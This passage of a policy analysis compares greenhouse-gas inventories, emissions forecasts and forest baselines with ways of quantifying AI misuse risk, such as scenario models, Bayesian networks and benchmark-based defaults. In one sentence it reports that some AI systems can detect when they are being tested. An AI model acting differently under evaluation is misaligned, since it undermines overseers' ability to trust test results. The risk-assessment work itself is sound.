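|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone re-estimate it later? | Yes, with better data for the same year | Yes, and the inventory for 2035 will replace it | Only until 2035, when the answer becomes yes or no |
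| Can an independent method check it? | For some gases, from measurements of the air | Only after 2035 | Other forecasters can make their own estimates, but nobody can measure it |
| Can you add it across sources? | Yes | Yes | Not in general |
| Can you assign it to a territory? | Mostly | Mostly | Only by a convention that states have not agreed |
| Does it stay the same when someone publishes it? | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |

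Adding is harder than it looks. If two power stations emit 10 million tonnes each, together they emit 20 million. If there are two independent ways for a catastrophe to happen, each with a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one is 19 per cent:

1 − (1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.1) = 0.19

With ten such ways, the chance is 65 per cent, not 100. If the two ways have a common cause, such as the theft of the same AI model, the combined chance could be as low as 10 per cent. Adding the chances works well enough when they are tiny and independent. Expected deaths can be added even when the causes are related, provided nobody counts the same victims twice. A state could therefore total its expected harm much as it totals its emissions, but it could not total its probabilities that way.

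AI risk is also harder to assign to a country than emissions are. A coal plant stands in one country, but a company in one country could train an AI system that runs on servers in a second and helps an attacker in a third harm people in a fourth. States had a milder version of this problem with fuel for international ships and aircraft, and they left those emissions out of their national totals.

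The last test matters most for anyone who wants to check a forecast. Publishing last year's emissions cannot change them, but publishing a warning may lead a government to act. If the predicted harm does not follow, the warning may have been wrong, or it may have prompted action that prevented the harm. Forecasters can avoid some of this ambiguity by stating a condition, such as "if governments take no further measures". But if governments do take further measures, nobody will observe what would have happened without them.

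### Thirty years without a catastrophe

People sometimes take a clean record as evidence that a risk is low. It is evidence, but weak evidence when the event is rare. If the risk is p in every year, the chance of getting through n years without a catastrophe is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

| Yearly risk | Chance of 4 clean years | Chance of 30 clean years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.996 | 0.97 |
| 1% | 0.96 | 0.74 |
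| 5% | 0.81 | 0.21 |

A yearly risk of 1 per cent is ten times as high as one of 0.1 per cent, but with either, 30 years would probably pass without the event. Someone who began by thinking the two values equally likely should, after 30 years without the event, give the lower one a probability of only 57 per cent. By the usual 95 per cent standard, 30 such years rule out only yearly risks above about 9.5 per cent, and ruling out a risk of 1 per cent would take about 300.

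The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year, which is doubtful for frontier AI. If the systems of 2026 are much more capable than those of 2023, a lack of serious incidents in 2023 is weak evidence about the risk in 2027.

Forecast probabilities can be tested when there are enough outcomes to count. A weather forecaster who often gives a 70 per cent chance of rain can check whether it rains on about 70 per cent of those days. Forecasts of AI catastrophe can't be checked this way because there won't be hundreds of catastrophes to count. Smaller incidents are more common, but to use them a forecaster has to assume how often a small incident turns into a large one.

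### How well states forecast their emissions

States also submit forecasts of their own emissions, which experts review. These forecasts resemble AI risk estimates more closely than the inventories do. The main kind is a projection "with existing measures", which includes policies the government has already adopted. A projection "with additional measures" adds policies the government is planning and has a realistic chance of adopting.

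The European Environment Agency's *Projections in hindsight* (2015) compares EU states' forecasts for 2010, with existing measures and without land use, with the inventories for that year. States had made the forecasts in four rounds. The table shows by what percentage they were too high:

| Round | Reporting states, on average | Denmark | Spain | Romania |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 5.5% | 18% | – | – |
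| 2007 | 10.2% | 10% | 27% | 66% |
| 2009 | 6.7% | 8% | 15% | 58% |
| 2011 | 1.7% | 2% | 0% | 63% |

The average rose in 2007 mainly because Bulgaria, France, Romania and Spain, which had not reported in 2005, submitted forecasts that were far too high. States prepared the 2011 forecasts during 2010 itself, before they had an inventory for that year, and Romania's was still wrong by 63 per cent. The country had overestimated its economic output by 17 per cent, which explains only part of the error. By comparison, Pulles found that most later revisions to inventory totals for 2008 were 3 per cent or less.

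The recession that began in 2008 accounts for some of the overestimates. Since it hit most of Europe at once, the 27 countries' results are not independent, and a different target year might have given a different picture. A forecast with existing measures can also turn out too high without being mistaken, because the government may adopt new policies after making it. The European Environment Agency wanted to separate these causes but could not, because states had not explained clearly enough which policies their forecasts included.

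Some forecasts contained hardly any information. The same EU states also had to forecast their emissions of four air pollutants, and in some years a third of the states gave their legal limit for 2010 as the forecast.

Reviewers mostly check whether a forecast is complete and whether the state has explained it. In March 2023 a team reviewed Slovakia's projections, which put emissions with existing measures at 41.3 million tonnes in 2030, up from 37.0 million in 2020. UNFCCC's *Report on the technical review of the eighth national communication* (2023) lists problems with the completeness and transparency of these projections. Slovakia expected emissions from transport to rise by 63 per cent over the ten years, but passenger traffic by only 28.5 per cent and freight by 6.3 per cent. The review team attributed the rise in emissions to growing demand for road transport, but that growth does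 not seem large enough to explain it.

*Analysis of Member States' 2025 GHG projections* (Martín Ortega, Akkermans and colleagues, 2025) describes how experts working for the European Environment Agency put 548 questions to 25 governments about their emissions forecasts. Of the questions, 229 were about completeness and only 25 about odd trends and outliers. In 18 countries, forecast emissions for at least one sector or gas were higher with additional measures than without them, so the experts asked for an explanation. Under their rules, a forecast is accurate if it is plausible and leans neither high nor low "as far as can be judged". The IPCC defines accuracy for inventories in similar words, but experts can judge much less about a year that has not happened yet.

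They also filled gaps. Romania submitted nothing in 2025, so they applied growth rates from its national energy and climate plan to its latest inventory. This resembles a Kyoto adjustment without the conservativeness factor, so Romania had no particular gain or loss from not submitting.

Forecasts for 2030 have since changed a great deal. CDE Almería's *Greenhouse gas emissions decreased by 2% last year across the European Union* reports that EU states together expected in 2022 to cut net emissions by 41 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030. In 2023 they expected to cut them by 48 per cent if they carried out their planned measures. The figure was 49 per cent in the European Environment Agency's *Total net greenhouse gas emission trends and projections in Europe* (2024). A year later it was 54 per cent, according to Textination's *European Environment Agency*, just short of the 55 per cent target.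 The early forecasts may have helped cause this change by showing governments how far they were from the target, in which case they will turn out to be wrong partly because governments responded to them.

### When a forecast sets the target

The EU's 2030 target is a cut from 1990 emissions, so a government cannot make it easier to meet by forecasting high emissions. Some countries instead promise a cut from their own forecast. Suppose a country predicts emissions of 150 million tonnes and promises to stay 20 per cent below that, at 120 million. If its emissions would have been 125 million without new policy, the promise requires a cut of only 5 million tonnes.

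Envirotec's *Countries fail to accurately report emissions* (2024) is, despite its title, about forecasts of this kind. Crespo Cuaresma and Lukas Vashold modelled emissions in 173 countries up to 2050, assuming business as usual. The official forecasts from Indonesia, Iran and Turkey were well above the model's. Such gaps are a good reason to question the official forecasts, but the error could be in the model's forecasts instead.

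Governments built forecasts into the Kyoto Protocol itself to deal with forests. A young forest absorbs a lot of carbon and an old one usually absorbs less, whatever its owners do, so a comparison with 1990 would reward or punish countries for the age of their trees. According to UNFCCC's *Kyoto Protocol Supplement*, states could choose whether to count forest management in the Protocol's first period but had to count it in the second, from 2013 to 2020. They compared their forests' actual uptake of carbon with a forest management reference level. *Accounting of GHG emissions and removals from forest management* explains that for most states this was a forecast of business as usual:

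Credits = actual uptake − forecast uptake

A country that forecast an uptake of 10 million tonnes a year and achieved 12 million earned credits for 2 million tonnes, up to a cap of 3.5 per cent of its base-year emissions. If the uptake fell short of the forecast, the difference counted against the country. Countries could therefore gain by predicting more logging, which lowered their forecast uptake. Switzerland assumed that it would harvest 35 per cent more trees. Austria's forests were absorbing 7.3 million tonnes a year, but Austria expected to cut more wood than the forests grew, so it forecast an uptake of only 2.1 million, excluding carbon stored in wood products. These may have been honest expectations, since governments were promoting wood as a fuel.

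### What reviewers could do about the forest forecasts

UNFCCC's *Synthesis report of the technical assessments of the forest management reference level* (2011) summarises the reviews. Six teams of six experts assessed 38 submissions over two weeks in Bonn. They took the assumptions behind each state's inventory to be accurate and focused on how the state had built its forecast.

Their questions led to some large changes. Italy raised its forecast uptake from 15.3 to 22.2 million tonnes a year, which made credits harder to earn. Bulgaria lowered its forecast from 9.3 to 8.0 million. Both had used a model that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre coordinated for 14 EU states. Most of these states ran the model again, mainly to match the forest areas in their inventories, use newer data and add carbon stores they had left out.

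The teams had less success assessing predictions of logging. They found that Germany had not documented its predicted harvest well enough for them to assess it thoroughly, and France's scenario was not really business as usual. They could only recommend that both countries explain more. UNFCCC (2011) notes that Sweden had described its methods well, which is a judgement about disclosure and not about whether the forecast was likely to come true.

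New Zealand's forecast was easier to test because its model also covered years that had already passed. The model's harvested area was 30 per cent smaller than the actual area in 2009 and 24 per cent smaller in 2010. This left too many mature trees in the model for later years, so the reviewers warned that the forecast might overstate future emissions. They suggested running the model again with a limit on the harvest of very old trees.

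### How the forest forecasts turned out

Zhang (2015) calculated that the reference levels put forest uptake at only a fifth of its historical average, although uptake had been steady or rising in most of the countries. On that basis, the possible credits came to 7.7 per cent of base-year emissions, more than the average Kyoto cut of 5 per cent and more than twice the cap.

*Science-based approach for credible accounting of mitigation in managed forests* (Grassi, Pilli and colleagues, 2018) compares the forecasts with what happened in the EU between 2013 and 2016. Loggers harvested about 45 million cubic metres less wood a year than states had forecast. The forests therefore absorbed more carbon than expected, enough to earn credits for 110 to 120 million tonnes a year, or 70 to 80 million after the cap. The capped amount equals about 1.3 per cent of the EU's 1990 emissions.

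To find out how much of this was a real change in forestry, the researchers modelled what would have happened if foresters had kept managing their forests as they did from 2000 to 2009, while the trees aged. Most of the credits disappeared under this baseline. They had come from increases in logging that governments had forecast but that never happened, partly because of the economic crisis. The study covers only the first four of the eight years, and its alternative baseline is also a model. But its two lead authors worked at the Joint Research Centre, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the faults of baselines their own institution had helped to build.

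States used fewer credits than these figures suggest. According to the European Commission's *Technical information to the Report on the additional period for fulfilling commitments* (2023), EU states, Britain and Iceland used 172.5 million units from forests and other land for the whole period, under 1 per cent of the 20.2 billion units they handed in. Italy accounted for 71 per cent of the land units. At the capped rate, eight years of forest credits would have been about 600 million units. A state with enough ordinary units didn't need credits, so the lower number doesn't show that the forecasts were better than Grassi and colleagues thought.

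### Technical corrections

A reference level from 2011 could become outdated because the forecast turned out wrong or because the state changed how it calculated the carbon in its forests. The rules allowed a correction only for a change in the calculation method.

*Closing the KP2* (Grassi and Abad Viñas, 2021) gives an example. A state forecast an uptake of 10 million tonnes a year and now reports 12 million. Its method has changed since the forecast, which would have been 10.5 million under the new method. To avoid earning credits for improving its method, the state must apply a technical correction of 0.5 million tonnes, and it earns credits for 1.5 million instead of 2 million.

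Correcting a forecast follows the same idea as recalculating an inventory's base year. States had to make a correction when they had new forest surveys, newly included stores of carbon or revised historical harvest data. They did not have to correct a wrong prediction about future logging, and they had to keep their original assumptions about policy when they recalculated the forecast. The credits were supposed to reward departures from those assumptions, so a state that had predicted too much logging kept the credits it gained as a result.

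The corrections that states had calculated by 2021 were sometimes as large as the forecasts themselves:

| Country | Original forecast of uptake (million tonnes a year) | After technical correction |
|---|---|---|
| France | 67.4 | 45.6 |
| Finland | 20.5 | 31.4 |
| Latvia | 16.3 | 4.6 |
| United Kingdom | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Slovakia | 1.1 | 3.7 |

These changes occurred even though the assumptions about how much wood people would cut stayed the same, which shows how much a baseline can depend on the method. If states agreed on a baseline for AI risk, they would need a similar rule. Otherwise, a government could report a fall in risk just by changing its model.

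The EU later tightened the rule for setting the baseline. *Impact of modelling choices on setting the reference levels* explains that for 2021 to 2025 each state had to assume that it would continue its forest management of 2000 to 2009. States could no longer include the future effects of their policies, as *Understanding the implications of the EU-LULUCF regulation for the wood supply* points out. The forecasts still account for ageing trees, and PEER's *Fit for purpose* reports that they assume about 18 per cent less uptake than the average for 2000 to 2009.

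The new rule makes baselines more comparable and harder to inflate, but not necessarily more accurate as forecasts. If a country is about to log more, a baseline that leaves this out will be wrong. The rule is tolerable for forests because forestry changes slowly, but for frontier AI, a baseline built on the practices of ten years earlier would be useless.

### Paying for emissions that did not happen

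Two other schemes pay for the difference between actual emissions and a baseline. Under UN rules from 2013, developing countries can seek payments for reducing deforestation. A country proposes a baseline, called a reference level, which usually starts from its average emissions from deforestation over a past period. It may argue for adjusting that level to fit its circumstances. Experts examine the data and methods and suggest improvements.

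Suppose the reference level is 50 million tonnes a year and actual emissions fall to 40 million. The country can claim a reduction of 10 million. But if beef prices also fell, and farmers would therefore have cleared less land and emitted only 42 million without the country's policies, those policies saved just 2 million. Satellites can show how much forest people cleared, but not how much they would have cleared without those policies. Researchers can compare the land with similar land outside the programme, but a programme that covers a whole country leaves no such land within its borders.

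The Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism did the same for single projects in developing countries, such as wind farms. A project earned credits for the difference between its emissions and a baseline, the emissions expected without the project. Countries with emissions targets could buy these credits. Private auditors, chosen and paid by the project's developers, checked each project against an approved method before a UN board registered it, and later checked its results.

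If a wind farm replaces coal power that would have emitted 100,000 tonnes, it earns 100,000 credits. If the developer would have built it anyway, the credits represent no extra savings, but their buyer can still emit 100,000 tonnes more. The developer and the buyer both gain from a generous baseline, which is the estimate of what emissions would have been without the project. By the European Commission's figures, Ireland and Portugal used 10.5 million of these credits towards their targets for 2013 to 2020. An auditor can confirm how much electricity a wind farm produced, but no later inventory can confirm the baseline, because the emissions it estimates never happened.

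These schemes show that governments with opposed interests will accept forecasts in a common system and let outsiders examine them, as premise 4 requires. The outsiders could judge a forecast's method and disclosure immediately, but its accuracy only once the forecast year had arrived. If the forecast described what would have happened under different policies, they could never judge its accuracy. The same would be true of an estimate of AI risk that assumes no new safeguards, as soon as a government introduced one.

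## Calculating AI risk with tiers, default values and common tables

Researchers already calculate some AI risks with an equation much like the one used for greenhouse-gas inventories. Most of their numerical work concerns cyberattacks, because they can start from records of past attacks. The two leading approaches are to multiply the numbers in a step-by-step scenario and to map the causes of a risk as a network of probabilities.

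### The scenario method

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiply how often someone starts a harmful sequence of events by the chance that it runs to the end and by the harm that results. For deliberate misuse, they split the first term in two:

Yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

The method has six steps:

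1. Choose the scenarios. In cybersecurity, combining types of attacker, target and attack gives about 560 possibilities, and the researchers keep a few that are realistic and that AI is likely to affect.
2. Break each scenario into steps that an expert can estimate.
3. Estimate every number for a world without AI, mostly from past incidents. This is the baseline.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do. In practice these are benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
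5. Ask experts how each number would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers in a Monte Carlo simulation.

Step 5 produces something close to a table of default emission factors. Experts estimate each number at about five levels of AI capability. For example, they might estimate the chance that a criminal group could write a certain kind of malware with an AI system that can solve one particular coding task but nothing harder. Anyone who knows a new system's benchmark score can then look up the matching values.

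Filling in the table for a single scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work. To save effort, the researchers skip any attack step that already succeeds more than 85 per cent of the time without AI, since AI could multiply that chance by at most 1 / 0.85, or about 1.18.

### Results for ransomware

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In the one they describe most fully, groups of about ten criminals break into small and medium-sized companies, copy and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom. The baseline is:

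10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The activity data here are much weaker than a count of cows. To estimate the number of groups, the researchers assumed that about 700 individuals or gangs carry out ransomware attacks and that 200 of these are groups of the right size. They then assumed that 40 per cent of these groups attack companies of this size, that 40 per cent of those both copy and encrypt data, and that 29 per cent of those get in through a software flaw. This gives about nine groups, which they rounded to ten, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

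Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI on this scenario. For all nine scenarios, the researchers also had a language model play the part of five security specialists. The simulated specialists' answers gave these totals for the ransomware scenario:

| AI available to attackers | Most likely yearly harm | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Best systems of late 2025 | $103 million | $9 million to $1.7 billion |
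| A system that solves every task in the benchmarks | $196 million | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

The top of the first range is about 200 times the bottom. Although $103 million is almost the same as the baseline, this does not mean that AI made no difference, because the baseline is a product of best guesses, while $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution with a long upper tail. The human experts estimated a larger increase in damage from AI, in some cases more than ten times as large.

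In the average estimates, the AI of late 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in two: spying by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies. According to the simulated specialists, AI tools would sometimes hinder these attackers. Their estimates also had narrower ranges than the baseline. Narrowing the range lowers the average of a distribution with a long upper tail even when the best guess stays the same, so part of the fall comes from the method. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

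### Networks of causes

The second approach comes from *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which proposes using Bayesian networks to determine when an AI system has made a risk intolerable. In these diagrams, each node is an uncertain variable and each arrow shows that one variable affects another. Every node has a table of probabilities that depend on the nodes pointing to it. When new evidence changes one node, a computer updates the rest.

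Here is an invented network with two nodes. Experts think there is a 20 per cent chance that malware written by an AI system is as good as an expert's. An attack succeeds 5 per cent of the time with expert-quality malware and 1 per cent of the time otherwise:

0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.8%

The experts' opinion can count as a number of observations that depends on how confident they are. Suppose it counts as ten observations, two of them expert-quality. If investigators then examine ten real samples and find that five are expert-quality, the estimate for the first node becomes (2 + 5) / 20, or 35 per cent, and the chance of a successful attack rises to 2.4 per cent.

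Jackson and colleagues use phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving attackers access) to show how to split a general worry into measurable variables, but they do not propose a definitive threshold. They criticise AI companies' own thresholds for their vague wording and because most treat a system as either dangerous or safe, with no probabilities. A few companies have used numbers. Magic, an AI developer, refers to a tenfold fall in the cost of finding new software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. OpenAI once suggested a doubling of an attacker's productivity but later dropped the figure.

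The two approaches overlap, since Murray and colleagues also use a Bayesian network to combine their numbers. A network of the second kind can include defenders' measures as nodes, whereas the nine cyberattack models leave out how defenders would respond to AI. But the number of probabilities a node needs doubles with each yes-or-no cause, so a node with ten causes needs 1,024. Standard networks also cannot contain loops, so they are poorly suited to modelling attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

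### An emission factor for AI

The scenario equation has the same form as the inventory equation:

Emissions = activity data × emission factor

Expected events = attempts × chance of success

Multiplying the expected events by the harm per event gives the expected harm. AI can change all three numbers:

Expected harm = (attempts × a) × (chance of success × s) × (harm × h)

The multipliers a, s and h are the effects of AI, and each equals 1 if AI makes no difference. Suppose that without AI, attackers make 20 attempts a year at a mass-casualty attack and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of success. AI then raises the number of attempts by half, to 30. The result depends heavily on s:

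| Effect of AI on success (s) | Calculation | Expected events per year |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline without AI | 20 × 0.1% | 0.02 |
| 1.2 | 30 × 0.12% | 0.036 |
| 2 | 30 × 0.2% | 0.06 |
| 10 | 30 × 1% | 0.30 |

If each event killed 1,000 people, the expected toll would be 36 deaths a year in the second row and 300 in the last. Two governments that agreed on everything except s could therefore report risks that differed by a factor of eight. For dairy cows, by contrast, the highest figure from any tier was less than 40 per cent above the lowest.

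A shared default value for s would remove that disagreement, but choosing it would require evidence. The obvious test is an "uplift study", in which some people attempt a task with AI and others without it. Nobody could run one for the whole attack, because detecting a doubling of the success rate from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent would take about 23,500 attempts in each group by the usual statistical standards (5 per cent significance and 80 per cent power). A single step where AI raises the success rate from 30 to 60 per cent would take only about 40 in each group. Researchers can therefore measure some of the steps and multiply the results.

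Doubling the success rate at one step doubles the chance of the whole attack only if AI leaves the other steps unchanged. The volunteers may be less determined or less skilled than real attackers. A study applies only to the AI system the volunteers used, so its result may be out of date within months. Incident records can't make up for these weaknesses yet, because they rarely show what AI contributed.

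For now, a default value for s would rest mainly on expert judgement. States could adopt one anyway, as they adopted fixed global warming potentials despite an uncertainty of 35 per cent. But the experts' and the simulated specialists' estimates of AI's effect on ransomware could differ by more than a factor of ten. A default chosen from such a range would make states' figures comparable, but not necessarily accurate.

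It would also have the same weakness as the default factor for leaking oil wells. If a government forced developers to make their systems harder to misuse, s would stay at 2, so the reported risk would not fall.

### What the inventory devices would become

The AI counterparts below are hypothetical, not an existing proposal:

| Inventory device | AI counterpart | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Estimated attempts × default success rate × default multipliers for the AI's capability level | No evidence fixes the defaults |
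| Tier 2 | The same equation with a country's own attack records and defences, or trials of a particular AI system | Trials are costly and soon out of date |
| Tier 3 | A full simulation of attackers, defenders and AI systems | Outsiders would struggle to check it |
| Key categories | Scenarios that make up most of the expected harm | The ranking depends on the least certain numbers |
| Common tables | The same list of scenarios, steps and units for every state | Agreed categories exist mainly for cyberattacks |
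| Notation keys | A code for every scenario without a number | A state may not know whether anyone is attempting it |
| Recalculation | Earlier years worked out again with the new method | Compilers may need AI systems that are no longer available |

Tier 1 might work better with broad bands than with single numbers. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a "semi-quantitative" approach, in which assessors give numerical values to ratings that would otherwise be verbal. Other researchers have proposed bands that each span an order of magnitude. With a band from 0.01 to 0.1 events a year, the results for s = 1.2 and s = 2 would fall into the same band and the result for s = 10 into the next one up. States would give up only precision that their estimates never really had, and a difference between two countries' bands would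 be more likely to reflect a real difference in risk.

Key scenarios would need a common unit, as gases do. Murray and colleagues measure all harm in dollars, which is convenient for ransomware but would force states to put a price on deaths. Here is an invented ranking that does so:

| Scenario | Events per year | Harm per event | Expected yearly harm | Running share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid attack | 0.06 | $10 billion | $600 million | 48% |
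| Engineered pathogen | 0.0001 | $5 trillion | $500 million | 89% |
| Payment system attack | 0.05 | $2 billion | $100 million | 97% |
| Water supply attack | 0.02 | $2 billion | $40 million | 100% |

Under the inventories' 95 per cent threshold, the first three scenarios are key. If the pathogen estimate is five times too low, its expected harm is $2.5 billion. The pathogen and the power grid then together make up 96 per cent of the total, and the payment system is no longer key. A government following the rule might stop studying attacks on payment systems because its guess about pathogens changed. Inventory compilers face a mild version of this problem, but their estimates for the largest sources are rarely wrong by a factor of five.

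Common tables need common categories. For cyberattacks, researchers can use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or stealing data. No equivalent exists for biological and chemical weapons, manipulation or loss of control (an AI system escaping human direction), according to the September 2026 workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues, which draws on a meeting of 22 experts. The participants also wanted standard templates for reporting test results, and thought developing such standards would help in the near term.

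Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose common tables for other AI risks. Every AI system would carry a machine-readable "manifest" with standard measures of bias, energy use and the origin of its training data. Governments could keep their own legal limits while reading the same file. They model its adoption on the component lists that software suppliers now provide, which became a standard requirement largely because the US government demanded them when buying software. None of the three measures is a probability of catastrophe, but a file like this could also hold scores on tests of dangerous abilities.

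When recalculating estimates, governments would have to distinguish changes due to better methods from changes due to more dangerous systems. Suppose a government used s = 1.2 last year and uses s = 2 this year. If the new value comes from a better study of last year's AI systems, last year's estimate should be raised from 0.036 to 0.06 events, which makes the trend flat. If attackers really have better systems this year, the old estimate should stand, and the risk has grown by two thirds. The workshop participants did not agree on how often to update a risk model, but most thought updates should not only follow a schedule but also be triggered by new evidence, such as the release of a much more capable system.

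The participants also expected the field to need several models of the same risk. If models with different assumptions agree, people can have more confidence in the result, and if they disagree, the differences show which assumptions matter. Using several models conflicts with the inventory approach, in which one agreed method makes countries' figures comparable. As a possible compromise, states could report the same types of input and analysts could run them through several models.

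### Steps that succeed or fail together

Multiplying the chances of several steps gives the right answer only if each one allows for what happened before it. Suppose an attack has three steps and attackers succeed at each of them half the time. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds 12.5 per cent of the time. But suppose half the attackers have a capable AI system and a 90 per cent chance at every step, while the rest have a 10 per cent chance. The average for each step is still 50 per cent, yet the whole attack succeeds far more often:

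0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5%

The workshop paper warns that AI abilities are probably linked in this way, since a system that is good at writing malware is likely to be good at hiding it too. Murray and colleagues deal with part of the problem by having experts estimate each step on the assumption that the previous one succeeded and that the AI has a given benchmark score. But the method does not link the chance of success to the number of attackers, although easier attacks should attract more people.

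The same issue affects the worked example. Suppose AI is equally likely to make no difference (a = 1, s = 1) or a large one (a = 2, s = 3). The averages are 1.5 and 2, as in the row that gave 0.06 events, but the expected number is:

0.02 × (1 × 1 + 2 × 3) / 2 = 0.07

A tier 1 table with a separate default for each multiplier would miss the links between them. Modellers could estimate these links explicitly, but five multipliers form ten pairs and ten form 45, and there is little evidence on how any pair is linked. A common method may work better with fewer steps, where experts estimate larger parts of an attack. Murray and colleagues accept a similar trade-off. Experts can judge small steps more easily, but if each expert imagines a different attack, the combined estimates may not describe any real one.

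### Worn-out benchmarks and missing baselines

A tonne of coal contains about as much carbon as it did in 1990, so compilers can use the same emission factor for decades. AI benchmarks become outdated much faster. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5 per cent of the tasks in Cybench, one of the two benchmarks in the cyberattack models. By late 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 per cent. Once systems solve nearly all the tasks in a benchmark, a table of default values based on its scores can't separate a more dangerous system from the ones before it.

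States would then have to switch benchmarks and retest older AI systems to keep the series consistent. Developers could allow the retests only if they had kept those systems. A common method would at least need to exclude benchmarks graded by another AI system, as Murray and colleagues already do, because an update to the grader would make old scores useless for comparison.

Benchmarks can also be poor predictors of the numbers they are used to estimate. The cyberattack models use Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, to estimate how much victims pay in ransom, because some of the puzzles involve encryption. The researchers acknowledge that the connection is probably weak. The workshop participants added that developers might tune systems to do well on a benchmark, and that some systems can detect when they are being tested.

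The baseline is also becoming harder to measure. The multipliers a, s and h compare attacks with AI to attacks without it. Murray and colleagues took their baseline mostly from data on the two or three years before attackers used AI widely. As more attackers use AI, fewer attacks will show what people can do without it, and researchers may have to rely on trials with volunteers. Some threats never had a baseline. If amateur hackers have never attacked a uranium plant, the number of attempts without AI is zero, and multiplying it by any value of a still gives zero. Loss of control has no baseline without AI either.

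Climate negotiators avoided part of this problem by choosing a base year. States could likewise measure AI risk against its level in a fixed year, such as 2026, given the AI systems that attackers had then. They would need to know only how much the risk had changed, not what it would have been without AI. The base year would have to stay the same as new systems came out. Jackson and colleagues criticise companies for comparing new AI systems with earlier ones, which can make a growing danger look normal. If each of ten successive releases raised the risk by 10 per cent over the last, every increase would look small, but the risk would reach 2.6 times its starting level.

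### The scenarios nobody listed

Compilers of a greenhouse-gas inventory start from a fairly complete list of the activities that produce emissions, though they can still leave out a source. No comparable list exists for AI systems, because they can do many kinds of work in many settings. The workshop paper concludes that many current methods may give only a lower bound on the risk, because they add up only the scenarios that someone thought of.

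The standard way to allow for the rest is a "leak" term, an extra probability for routes to harm that the model does not include. If a catastrophe can happen by two listed routes, each with a 1 per cent chance, and unlisted routes together have a chance L, the chance of at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.01) × (1 − L)

The result is 2 per cent with L = 0 and almost 4 per cent with L = 2 per cent. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that L is important but set it to zero to keep their first models simple. In inventory terms, they have marked every route they left out as "not occurring", when "not estimated" would be more accurate.

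Notation keys could at least make such gaps visible. If a state wrote "not estimated" for AI-assisted attacks on water supplies, other governments could ask why. But the table would have no row in which to enter a key for a scenario nobody has imagined. The inventories' limit on insignificant sources would not help either, since a state must roughly estimate a source before leaving it out.

A lower bound can still show that a risk is already too high, or which of two defences would reduce the listed risks more. The workshop participants noted that two models could give very different estimates of yearly damage and still rank defences in the same order. But a low total cannot show that an AI system is safe to release. A regulator with a limit of 0.05 events a year could reject a system on an estimate of 0.06, but should not approve one on an estimate of 0.036 without considering what the list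 omits.

### Reporting capability instead of risk

Given these problems, states might do better to report what they can measure now. They could publish AI systems' test scores, the results of uplift studies and the number of recorded attacks, and leave the multiplication to others. Other people could repeat the tests and counts, which they cannot do with a probability of catastrophe.

States could even agree on a limit based on such a measurement. One candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text:

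Perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to one half, the perplexity falls to 2. Developers can calculate perplexity with little computing power, and they can compare results if they use the same text and count its pieces in the same way.

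But perplexity misses much of what makes an AI system capable, such as the ability to use hacking tools or carry out a long plan. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, can make a system better at such tasks without making it better at predicting text. A developer could therefore stay within a limit on perplexity while its systems became more capable, much as a country can lower its reported emissions by importing electricity instead of generating it.

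Even a perfect measure of capability would not measure risk. The workshop paper calls capabilities sources of risk, because the harm also depends on who uses a system, what they attack and how well the target is defended. The cyberattack models leave out safeguards by assuming that attackers can use everything an AI system can do. Murray and colleagues suggest that later versions could multiply the result by the chance that attackers get past the safeguards. If that chance were 10 per cent for a highly capable system, that system could pose less risk than a weaker one that anyone could download and modify.

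Capability figures would therefore be closer to activity data than to emissions. Tonnes of coal burned are a good guide to carbon dioxide emissions because the emission factor for coal varies little, whereas the factor for converting a test score into expected deaths is mostly unknown. States could still agree to publish the inputs before agreeing on that factor. If two governments reported their recorded attempts, test scores and safeguards in the same table, a third government could calculate both countries' risk with s = 2 and again with s = 10, and check whether the same country had the higher risk both times.

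## Reviewing a state's estimate of AI risk

Suppose a government fills in such a table and multiplies the figures itself. It reports 30 attempts a year at an AI-assisted mass-casualty attack, each with a 0.2 per cent chance of success, which gives 0.06 expected successes a year. Foreign experts could check much of this estimate as inventory reviewers check emissions, but not whether 0.06 was right.

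### What reviewers could check

The findings below are invented:

| Part of the estimate | What reviewers would do | Possible finding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Repeat the calculation | The total uses a success rate of 2 per cent, but the text gives 0.2 |
| Completeness | Compare the scenarios with an agreed list | The state wrote "not occurring" for attacks on water supplies, but its police recorded two attempts |
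| Documentation | Trace each number to its source | The success rate comes from an unpublished survey of four officials |
| Consistency | Compare the estimate with earlier years | The risk halved because the state switched benchmarks and did not recalculate last year's figure |
| Disagreement | Read the individual experts' answers | The state dropped the two highest answers without explanation |
| National institution | Interview staff and read the law | The office cannot require developers to hand over test results |

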